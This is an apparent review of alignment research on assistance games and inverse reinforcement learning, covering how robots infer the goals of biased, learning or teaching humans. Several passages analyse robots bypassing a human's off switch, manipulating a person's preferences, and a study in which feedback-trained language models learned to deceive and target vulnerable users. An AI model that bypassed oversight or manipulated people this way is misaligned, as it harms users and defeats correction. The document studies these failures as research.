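| Size of rewards | Losses weigh more or less than gains |
| Adding up rewards over time | Only the most intense moment counts |
| Weight on the future | Steep discounting; a short planning horizon; hyperbolic discounting, where impatience is greatest about the near future |

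In the first experiment, a robot watched a human act in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible goals in each, and knew the human's exact bias. For every bias except the one about losses and gains, the robot learned more from at least one setting of the bias than from rational behaviour. Chan and colleagues had expected a rational human to be the easiest to learn from.

In a driving simulation, drivers who planned less far ahead revealed more about their goals. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they cared about. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged, unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. With four possible goals, watching a three-step driver removed about half of the robot's uncertainty about the driver's goal, while watching a seven-step driver removed almost none.

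Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments an observer can learn nothing about a person's goal from rational behaviour but can learn it completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour. A rational person who prefers tea to coffee picks tea every time, however strong or weak her preference. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes picks coffee, and how often she does shows how strongly she prefers tea. Although such noise can give a robot a reason to bypass her off switch, it can also help the robot learn what she wants.

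These gains depend on the robot knowing the human's bias. When Chan and colleagues had the robot use a Boltzmann model for a human who actually had a different bias, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior belief. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases.

An approximate model of the human's bias was often enough to avoid this. A robot that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise, as did a robot that confused steep discounting with a short planning horizon. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot still needs a precise model to benefit from irrationality rather than only limit the damage, and that most of their environments were very simple.

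### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

A robot might try to learn the bias and the goal together from what the human does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this requires further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The robot sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

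Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner may produce the same behaviour whatever reward function it is given. The robot can therefore never rule out a reward function by watching the human. In the lunch example, the woman would make the same purchases whether she loves sandwiches and plans well, loves curry and plans badly, or wants nothing at all and buys sandwiches by reflex.

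This ambiguity remains even if the robot knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning shrink when the robot watches her in many different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever policy the robot follows, even with complete knowledge of her behavior, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

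Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that explain a person's behaviour contain enough information to compute that behaviour. From the behaviour, a few extra lines of code produce each of three absurd explanations:

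- she has no preferences, and her planner always produces this behaviour;
- she gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational;
- she gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and is perfectly anti-rational.

Each of these explanations is therefore almost as short as the shortest possible one. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's valuations of chocolate more than those of wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but leave this as a conjecture.

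Their result about reversed goals does not depend on the conjecture. Negating both the true planner and the true reward gives a new pair that predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple, but a robot that acted on it would work against everything the person wants. A preference for simplicity therefore barely helps the robot choose between the two pairs.

Reading the person's mind would only partly help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning and calls when it is high, she wants the money. But an observer can tell this only if they already know which part of the procedure represents "chance of winning", and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain that way.

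### The assumptions that help

People routinely judge each other's goals and weaknesses, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, that do not come from observation alone. Shah and colleagues proposed three such assumptions for robots and tested two combinations of them.

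The first assumption is that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This is not enough to infer what she wants, because someone with the opposite goals who always planned to do as badly as possible at them would behave the same way and be just as consistent. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the person plans close to optimally or that the robot already knows what she wants in some tasks.

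These two assumptions lead the robot to different conclusions about the sandwich buyer. If it assumes she is close to optimal, it will still tend to infer that she likes sandwiches. Suppose instead that it knows she needs stamps, and sees her give up when the first shop has none, although the next shop sells them. It can then learn that she does not look far ahead and apply this to her lunches. This works only if she is equally short-sighted about stamps and food. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a person's planning method stays the same, since people may have different habits for different tasks.

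They tested the idea in simulated mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A neural network learned the demonstrator's planning method, and the robot then used the network to infer the rewards. The table gives the reward the robot obtained by acting on these inferences, as a percentage of the maximum. A "tempted" demonstrator plans to reach a large reward but gives in to a smaller one on the way.

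| Demonstrator | Exact planner, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Network, learns from known goals | Network, learns, assumes near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98 | 74 | 87 | 89 |
| Tempted | 96 | 74 | 91 | 88 |
| Short-sighted | 88 | 77 | 81 | 83 |
| Overconfident | 98 | 71 | 82 | 87 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Tempted and noisy | 48 | 77 | 99 | 76 |
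| Average of all 12 types | 72 | 80 | 90 | 86 |

Learning the demonstrator's bias worked better on average than assuming a fixed bias, but Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. When the demonstrator was optimal, replacing the exact planner with a neural network lowered performance by about ten percentage points. They judged this loss to be larger than the gain from learning the bias.

These mazes were also a mild test of patterned bias. A robot that wrongly assumed that the tempted or overconfident demonstrator was optimal still got at least 96 per cent of the reward. Shah and colleagues suggest this was because such demonstrators usually end up on the best square anyway, and a robot that can find that square needs to know little else. Random noise in the demonstrator's choices lowered this robot's reward far more. Learning the demonstrator's pattern helped most clearly when the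 demonstrator was both tempted and noisy, but only if the robot had seen tasks with known goals.

Shah and colleagues' method needed the extra assumption. When they did not start the network off as an optimal planner or give it any known goals, the robot got 3 per cent of the maximum reward.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on such assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that methods based on behaviour alone need strong assumptions, and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and training a model to predict reward directly from behaviour. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a robot with the wrong model of how a person makes decisions still infers a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own. The robot may be unable to detect the error from the inferred reward alone.

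Even the right decision model leaves some ambiguity about the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that adding Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)] to the reward, for any bounded function Φ of the state, leaves behaviour unchanged, because the additions cancel from one step to the next. Still, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the learned reward carries over to new environments if the ones the robot has seen differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds a similar ambiguity about beliefs, since behaviour only partly reveals how an agent thinks the world works. For example, the woman might buy sandwiches because she believes the curry stall has closed.

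The learning property holds if the robot has a correct model of the human's bias. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a roughly correct model was often good enough. If the robot mistakes the bias for random noise, the property can fail, as the papers acknowledge. Chan and colleagues conclude that designers should probably stop assuming that humans are rational.

### People who plan only part of the way

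A more realistic model of how people plan can supply the missing assumption. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches for a plan until a limited budget of effort runs out, follows the most promising partial plan she has found, and then searches again. In one of the paper's puzzles, a player spends her only key on a door that brings her closer to a blue gem, then finds that she needed two more keys to reach it. The observer should infer that she wanted the blue gem, even though she failed to get it.

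Their program keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person's actions go beyond it, and gives more weight to guesses that fit those actions. On ten paths, six of which involved detours or failures, its conclusions correlated at 0.89 with those of eight human observers. A standard method that assumed Boltzmann noise reached 0.51, even though it was given the complete paths in advance. After a player turned back, the standard method kept favouring the wrong gem as the goal, because random noise makes undoing one's own steps fairly likely.

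The advantage in accuracy was less clear. The new program named the right goal more often than this standard method early in the path in three of four domains, but less often towards the end in all four. The standard method did much worse in most domains when it could not see the paths in advance. On paths from five real people, the new program was right 79 per cent of the time in one domain and 73 per cent in another, so it could work with planners that its model did not describe exactly.

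The observer in this study only watches. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) puts a similar human model into an assistance game. The human uses limited search to plan for both players, carries out her part of the plan and may ask for help in words. The robot infers her goal from her actions and words, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. In two simulated domains, the robot was more accurate and more helpful than OpenAI's GPT-4V and than methods that used only actions or took instructions literally.

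The 2024 paper also describes a mistake that a robot can make when it takes part in the activity it observes. If the robot treats its own behaviour as part of the human's plan, it may infer from its own inaction that she wants something she doesn't need help with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by letting the robot learn only from her actions and words.

Later work has widened the range of goals rather than the range of biases. The 2020 program chose from a short list of goals, whereas *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) generates possible goals from what the person has done so far. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) returns to Boltzmann noise and acknowledges that this covers only unsystematic errors.

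### Overriding a biased human

None of these papers contains an off switch, so they leave the deference property untested. They do not test the shared-interest property either.

The rule derived from Wängberg and colleagues still partly applies to biased humans, because it depends on how often the human is right, not why she is wrong. In the running example, suppose a short-sighted overseer stops every bad action, but also stops the third of good actions whose benefits come late. Waiting for her is then worth only 6, less than acting at once, so a robot that knows her bias will bypass her. A robot that wrongly thinks she is rational will defer to her, which leaves her worse off on average.

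Armstrong and Mindermann come closest to discussing the off switch in an appendix about a robot that can override a person's behaviour, for example through propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. If the person is not fully rational, a robot that knows her reward function benefits from turning her into someone who pursues it perfectly. They call this the darker side of an earlier argument that a robot should not blindly obey an irrational human.

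The robot may also override a rational person. Suppose that her own choices would earn her a reward of 0.5. The robot could instead make her want something trivial and easy to get, which would lower her true reward to 0.497. Suppose also that the robot sees a 1 per cent chance that these new wants would be her real ones, in which case satisfying them would be worth 1. Overriding her then has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.497, or about 0.502, so the robot does it, although it is 99 per cent sure that this makes her worse off. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model does not yet include concepts such as mental integrity and self-determination, which might rule this out.

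## Humans who are still learning what they want, or whose wants change

The humans in the earlier models make many kinds of mistakes, but they know what they want, and their wants don't change. Real people often have to try something before they know whether they like it, and their tastes change with experience. If a person is only learning what she likes, the robot still has a fixed goal to discover, but if her wants change, it may have no single goal to serve.

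### Learning by trying

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* kept θ fixed but hid it from the human. Lawrence Chan, its first author, wrote in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that he found it "very weird" that CIRL assumes people know their reward function, because they can't easily predict whether they will like durian or cilantro without tasting it.

The model builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown. Each round of the assistive version has three steps:

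1. The human asks for an option, based on what she has tried so far and how it went.
2. The robot chooses an option, which need not be the one she asked for.
3. The human sees the robot's choice and experiences the reward.

The robot sees her requests but never the rewards. The two try to minimize regret, the total reward they lose compared with choosing the best option in every round.

If the human already knows her tastes and asks for her favourite more often than for anything else, a robot that always chooses her most frequent request has a finite expected regret, however long the game lasts. By contrast, the regret of a player who starts out ignorant grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, even if the player sees every reward.

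If she is still learning, the same robot can stop her from finding out what she prefers. Suppose she knows that she enjoys custard half of the time. She would enjoy durian ice cream 80 per cent of the time, but her first servings happen to be bad. She then asks for custard almost every day, and the robot soon serves nothing else. If she occasionally asks for durian to give it another chance, the robot treats the request as a mistake and brings custard. Without the robot, those requests would have led her to discover that she prefers durian. Chan and colleagues prove that this robot can get stuck on the worse option for ever when it helps someone who always asks for whatever has gone best so far.

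The robot can solve this by experimenting on her behalf. It serves each dessert on scheduled days that become increasingly rare, and on all other days it serves the one she has requested most often. Her impression of each dessert then approaches the truth, while the share of days spent on experiments falls to zero. In the paper's model, the average regret per round provably falls to zero too, provided that she asks most often for the dessert with the best record so far.

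### Good learners and helpful learners

Someone who learns badly alone may still be easy to help. Chan and colleagues consider a human who follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, asking for the same option again if the last one was good and for a different one if it was bad. Alone, she never settles on one option, and with the two desserts above she would go on eating custard about 29 per cent of the time. But the robot can infer from each request exactly whether the last serving was good, so it has all the information she has and can apply the best possible learning strategy to it.

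The paper also shows that for the robot to pick the best of N options with a chance of error of at most f, her requests must carry at least (1 − f) · log₂N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. For 16 options and a 5 per cent chance of error, that is 2.8 bits.

In the experiments, simulated humans chose among four options for 50 rounds, and each round gave a reward of 0 or 1. Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to play the robot. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

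| Human's strategy | Robot knows the strategy | Robot assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the best option so far, with occasional random requests | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: asks for each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit: favours options she knows little about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
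| Gittins index: close to the best possible learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With help, the win-stay-lose-shift human had a regret of 3.5, almost as low as the 3.2 of the Gittins human working alone. Across strategies, the more a human's first five requests revealed about the best option, the lower her regret with help (a correlation of −0.82). This supports the claim that better learners are not always easier to assist. But help never has to make a good learner worse off, because the robot can always copy her requests. Chan and colleagues attribute the small loss in the Gittins row to imperfect training.

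A robot that ignored the human's learning usually did harm, but a rough model of that learning was sometimes enough. The robot trained for the human in the first row also helped the humans in the next three rows, but the first human benefited only from a robot with the correct model of her.

In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan calls the finding about good learners "pretty obvious" and treats the trap as the main result. Chan also worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting, wishes the paper had used data from real people, and says nobody in AI safety has really built on it. Outside that field, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) added a human who misjudges risks and a robot that sees a rough label for each reward.

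### When the robot can change what people want

The bandit model still has one true reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, θ describes a person's whole cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each of the robot's actions may change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, which can be used to evaluate any action at any time. The robot knows every reward function and how θ changes, so it has nothing left to infer. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulties they find remain even with full knowledge.

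In their main example, a robot can leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. If the robot then leaves him alone, he returns to his original state. The two versions of Bob judge each step as follows:

| | Robot leaves Bob alone | Robot shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the robot maximizes the satisfaction Bob feels at each step. Over ten steps, leaving him alone gives a total reward of 10 × 10 = 100. Showing him conspiracy theories every time gives −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. The robot therefore converts him, although the same plan is worth −1,000 by his original preferences.

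Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the robot should maximize:

| Who judges the robot's plan | Treatment of original Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: Bob at each step judges that step | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final: Bob at the end judges every step | Converts him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial: Bob at the start judges every step | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever he first wanted |
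| Natural shifts: Bob as he would have become without the robot | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him change for the better |
| Constrained real-time: as real-time, but the robot may not affect how he changes | Leaves him alone | Also rules out influence he would welcome |
| Myopic: Bob now judges only the next step | Leaves him alone | Allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged: one chosen version of Bob judges every step | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
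| ParetoUD: every version must find the plan at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Some definitions that protect Bob fail in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. If the robot's actions are judged by Derek's initial preferences, the robot pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. The natural-shifts definition gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the robot.

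Limiting how far ahead the robot plans does not solve the problem either. The robot benefits from converting Bob only over three or more steps, so it would not convert him if it planned over fewer. But clickbait is rewarded within a single step, and only a longer plan accounts for the user's resulting loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons, which could in turn reward slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addiction.

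The paper's own proposal is a definition called ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". Among the plans that every version of the person accepts, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. This can allow useful influence. For example, someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher may be glad of a push in either direction, if all the possible future selves agree that staying stuck is worst. But in Bob's case, any conspiracy theory makes the plan worse for his original self, so the robot can only leave him alone.

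Carroll and colleagues answer the possible defense that converting Bob is right because he ends up so pleased. They give a case in which a robot maximizing real-time satisfaction influences a person even though both her original and influenced selves prefer to be left alone. Her original self values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while her influenced self values them at 25 and 20. The robot influences her at every step except the last, because the 20 her influenced self gets from being influenced is more than the 5 her original self gets from being left alone.

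Carroll and colleagues base their most general argument on the example of Diana, who is lying tired on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudging until she has energy, then welcomes it. They give her the same payoffs as Bob, so any formula that uses only the structure of the problem must treat the two alike. Yet many people would want an AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. Adding the facts that distinguish them to the model might solve this, but they argue that collecting all such facts from people and turning them into rewards would be very hard in practice.

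Mathematically, θ could instead stand for a deeper, fixed preference about how one's own tastes should change. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has decided how to weigh a person's different selves, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a fixed reward. But the proof doesn't show how to weigh them, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method could recover such a preference from people's biased and inconsistent answers.

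These examples are tiny and invented, so they can't show how often each definition would fail. The authors also acknowledge that they used their own judgement to label outcomes acceptable or unacceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

Later work has looked for more information to put into the model. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticizes models that record what people want but not why. In such a model, society's rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change of taste. Recording reasons might help a robot distinguish Diana from Bob, but the robot would still have to judge which reasons are good. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that someone's preferences at one moment can misrepresent her longer-term values, and proposes governing AI's influence on preferences instead of trying to avoid it.

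Assistance game research has done less to relax the assumption that the human knows the objective. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still make this assumption in their 2026 paper. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ differ from round to round, but the human knows its current value whenever she acts.

### Deferring to a provisional or altered judgement

Chan and colleagues also tested a version of the bandit that resembles the off-switch game. In each round, the robot either chooses an option itself or lets the human choose. The trained robot first tried options on its own so that the human could discover her tastes, then deferred to her for a while, and finally chose her apparent favourite without asking.

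The off-switch example (+10 with probability 0.9, otherwise −20) shows why this can make sense. Suppose the robot can repeat the action ten times, with the same result each time, and the human refuses anything unfamiliar but judges perfectly once she has experienced it. If the robot waits from the start, she refuses every time and both get 0. If it never asks, their expected total is 70. The robot does best by bypassing the switch once and then deferring to her verdict, for an expected total of 7 + 9 × 9 = 88. This is harmless with desserts but dangerous when an action can't be undone, and the robot is the one judging whether it can.

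The robot doesn't have this incentive if the human explores optimally, because in the bandit it never knows more than she does and so can't improve on her choices. The deference property therefore still holds for a human who is learning what she wants, provided she explores optimally.

The learning property holds if the robot knows how the human learns. If it wrongly assumes she already knows her tastes, it can end up worse informed than when it started. In the experiments, this happened after only five requests with three of the five learning strategies. Chan and colleagues did not test the shared-interest property.

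When the robot can change what the human wants, the deference property no longer holds. Suppose Bob has an off switch and the robot maximizes his real-time satisfaction. If the robot asks before the first step, Bob refuses, and his total satisfaction over ten steps is 100. If it shows him one conspiracy theory without asking, his preferences change, he agrees to each of the nine remaining steps, and the total is 800. Although the robot looks perfectly obedient after the first step, it has gained 700 by bypassing the switch once.

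Judging the robot by Bob's original preferences postpones the problem. If Bob later comes to believe in conspiracy theories on his own, the robot has a reason to ignore what he then asks for. Carroll and colleagues don't analyse an off switch, but they remark in an appendix that an AI can commit to a plan, "assuming the person cannot switch it off".

They don't test the learning property either, since their robot already knows θ. The property would also need a new definition, because it describes a belief moving towards one true goal, and evidence of what someone wanted last year may be out of date.

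The shared-interest property no longer holds, because the human's beliefs are part of θ. A robot can now change θ by deceiving her, and so raise its score by getting her to judge its actions more generously.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed similar behaviour in language models trained on feedback from simulated users, which reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. The models were maximizing approval rather than playing an assistance game, but approval is also a judgement that the AI can influence before being scored on it.

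*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for such influence in real conversations with chatbots. One of its categories, "value judgment distortion", covers cases where the AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect the user's authentic values. Applying this category requires deciding which values are authentic, and Bob's two selves would give different answers.

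## Humans who teach the robot and humans who do not

In an assistance game, the human may act against her immediate interest to show the robot what she wants. A human who chooses actions partly to reveal her goal is called pedagogic, and one who only pursues it is called literal. A robot is also called literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of human it expects. A pedagogic robot learns quickly from a human who teaches, but it may mistake a literal human's actions for teaching.

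### Why an expert is not the best teacher

Many methods for training robots from demonstrations assume that the demonstrator is an expert who earns as much reward as possible while the robot watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a game about office supplies to prove that doing so is not always her best choice, even when the robot learns in the way best suited to expert demonstrations.

A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

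An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, when all three choices are worth the same. A robot that expects an expert therefore takes two staples to mean that θ is somewhere below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. The human's choice leads to these totals:

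| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each gives the highest total when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of two staples loses her 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's output to her from 45.9 to 50. If the robot learns that she behaves this way, its best responses stay the same, so neither player has a reason to change.

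The gain in this game is small. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.3. The theorem shows only that expert demonstration can be worse than the best lesson.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer benefit from teaching in a simulation where a human steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to collect rewards by itself. The simulated expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teacher visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 random reward functions, teaching beat expert demonstration on all three of the paper's measures.

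The teacher did best when the robot expected her actions to be moderately noisy. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what she does, and one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many goals that share the same best path.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach the robot. Teaching would violate the assumption that the robot is watching an expert, which suggests designing the robot to interpret users' actions as teaching.

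### A robot that expects lessons

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) worked out how a robot could interpret a human teacher who makes random errors. They call the robot pragmatic, after the way a listener infers what a speaker means from what she chose to say.

Their human is Boltzmann-rational, but she values each action partly for its effect on the robot's belief. If b is that belief, she chooses action a with a probability proportional to

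exp(Q(b, a; θ) / β),

where Q is the total reward the pair can expect after the action and β is her noise level. The robot uses the same probabilities in Bayes' rule to update b. This makes the definition circular, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and the right interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues look for values that satisfy both conditions at once, working backwards from the end of the task.

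In one cooking example, a human wants soup but the robot initially thinks she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, and it does not infer that she wants soup. A pedagogic robot reasons that she would have added spinach to show that she wanted salad, so she probably wants soup. She takes the same actions with both robots, but only the pedagogic one makes the right meal.

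In a version with four recipes, Fisac and colleagues compared a literal human-robot pair with a pedagogic one. The table shows how often each pair made the right meal.

| Human's noise level | Literal pair | Pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfectly rational) | 71% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 1 | 24% | 29% |

A slightly noisy teacher paired with a robot that expected teaching did better than a perfect expert paired with a robot that took the human's actions literally. Malik and colleagues later used their faster planning method to find similar teaching behaviour in larger cooking games.

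Fisac and colleagues say that their paper shows that value alignment is possible in practice, but they tested the robot only with a simulated human that followed exactly the model the robot assumed. Their evidence about real people comes from earlier cognitive science by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, which found that people teach and learn from one another in roughly this way. The four-recipe comparison also changed the human and the robot together, so it does not show what happens when only one of them is pedagogic.

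The model also assumes that the human can work out what the robot currently believes. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues instead have the human estimate the robot's beliefs and update that estimate as she watches it act. Their method still requires her to keep choosing actions that distinguish her goal from the alternatives, and it fails if her choices are too random.

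### When the robot is wrong about being taught

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse for a robot to treat a teacher as literal or to treat a literal person as a teacher. In their opening example, a robot watches someone walk and tries to infer whether it may cross the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal human walks on either surface with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

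Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and then sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability to one third. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the human is literal, the pedagogic robot may now be wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

To put numbers on this, suppose that crossing the grass later is worth 3 if it is allowed and −1 if it is not, and that taking the pavement is worth 0. The literal robot always crosses, since even a one-third chance makes crossing worthwhile. The pedagogic robot crosses only if it has seen her on the grass. Their average payoffs are:

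| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings rank in this order, apart from ties, in every game with a shared payoff. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones, and U the payoff of a pair. The proof takes three lines:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
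- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with a literal robot.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

A pedagogic robot paired with a literal human always performs worst or ties for worst. The proof requires only that the human's teaching not make things worse with a literal robot, so she need not be a perfect teacher. The robot must respond perfectly to the kind of human it expects, which is a stricter condition.

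Given this ranking, the literal robot is safer in the worst case, but not always better on average. In the grass example, a pedagogic robot gets more reward if over a third of the people it meets are teachers. A designer needs to know how people behave to choose between the robots.

### Demonstrations from sixty people

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online for an earlier study. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which one applied and earned a bonus of two cents per point.

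Part of the experiment's design was to vary people's motivation. In the literal condition, people earned points only for their own moves. In the pedagogic condition, they were told that another person would watch the demonstration and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. People in the pedagogic condition were more likely to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles.

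Each robot watched the demonstrations and inferred the reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach. The theorem also predicts that the pedagogic robot does best with teachers, but the literal robot was slightly more accurate with them, although the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers, who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot was more accurate.

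One reason is that many of the people trying to teach did not behave as the pedagogic model predicted. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of those in the pedagogic condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

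Letting each simulated person switch between teaching and simply doing the task gave a similar result. When everyone taught on half of their moves, the pedagogic robot was right 97 per cent of the time. When the share varied from person to person, as it did in the data, its accuracy fell to 90 per cent again.

Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this explains only part of the result. At 90 per cent, the pedagogic robot would still have outperformed the literal one. Real people must have differed from the model in other ways that reduced the pedagogic robot's performance more, and nobody had identified these. The participants also thought they were teaching a person, and people may teach robots differently.

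Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to build robots that are easy to teach than robots that look for hidden lessons in what people do. People may find a simple robot easier to understand, and so easier to teach.

### Better predictions can lead to worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people, one that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. This model predicted the moves of people who were trying to teach far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model did, but it did not improve the robot's inferences about the reward function.

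They use a small example to show how this can happen. A dataset records nine actions by people with one of two goals, A or B. Two models agree about people with goal A but differ about people with goal B:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, number observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal B, number observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Goal B, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
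| Goal B, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. Given the goals, it assigns the nine actions a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, which is four times the probability model 2 assigns them, (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵.

Now suppose that a robot starts with even odds on the two goals and uses each model to infer the goal behind each action. Both models correctly attribute action 1 to goal A and action 3 to goal B, so they differ only on the three cases of action 2. Model 1 makes the two goals equally likely in each case, so it assigns the three true goals a probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives goal A a probability of 1/3 and goal B a probability of 2/3. One of the three cases came from A and two came from B, so it assigns the true goals a probability of (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. Model 2 is therefore better at inferring goals, even though it is worse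 at predicting actions.

The paper misprints the last exponent as 3. The correct exponent, 2, gives a figure that supports the claim, whereas 3 would give 8/81, or about 0.099, which is less than 1/8 and would contradict it.

A model can predict actions well because it is accurate about which actions are common overall, or because it is accurate about how actions differ between goals. Only the second kind of accuracy helps a robot infer a goal. Model 2 greatly underestimates how often people with goal B take action 3. This makes its predictions worse but doesn't harm its inferences, because only people with goal B ever take that action.

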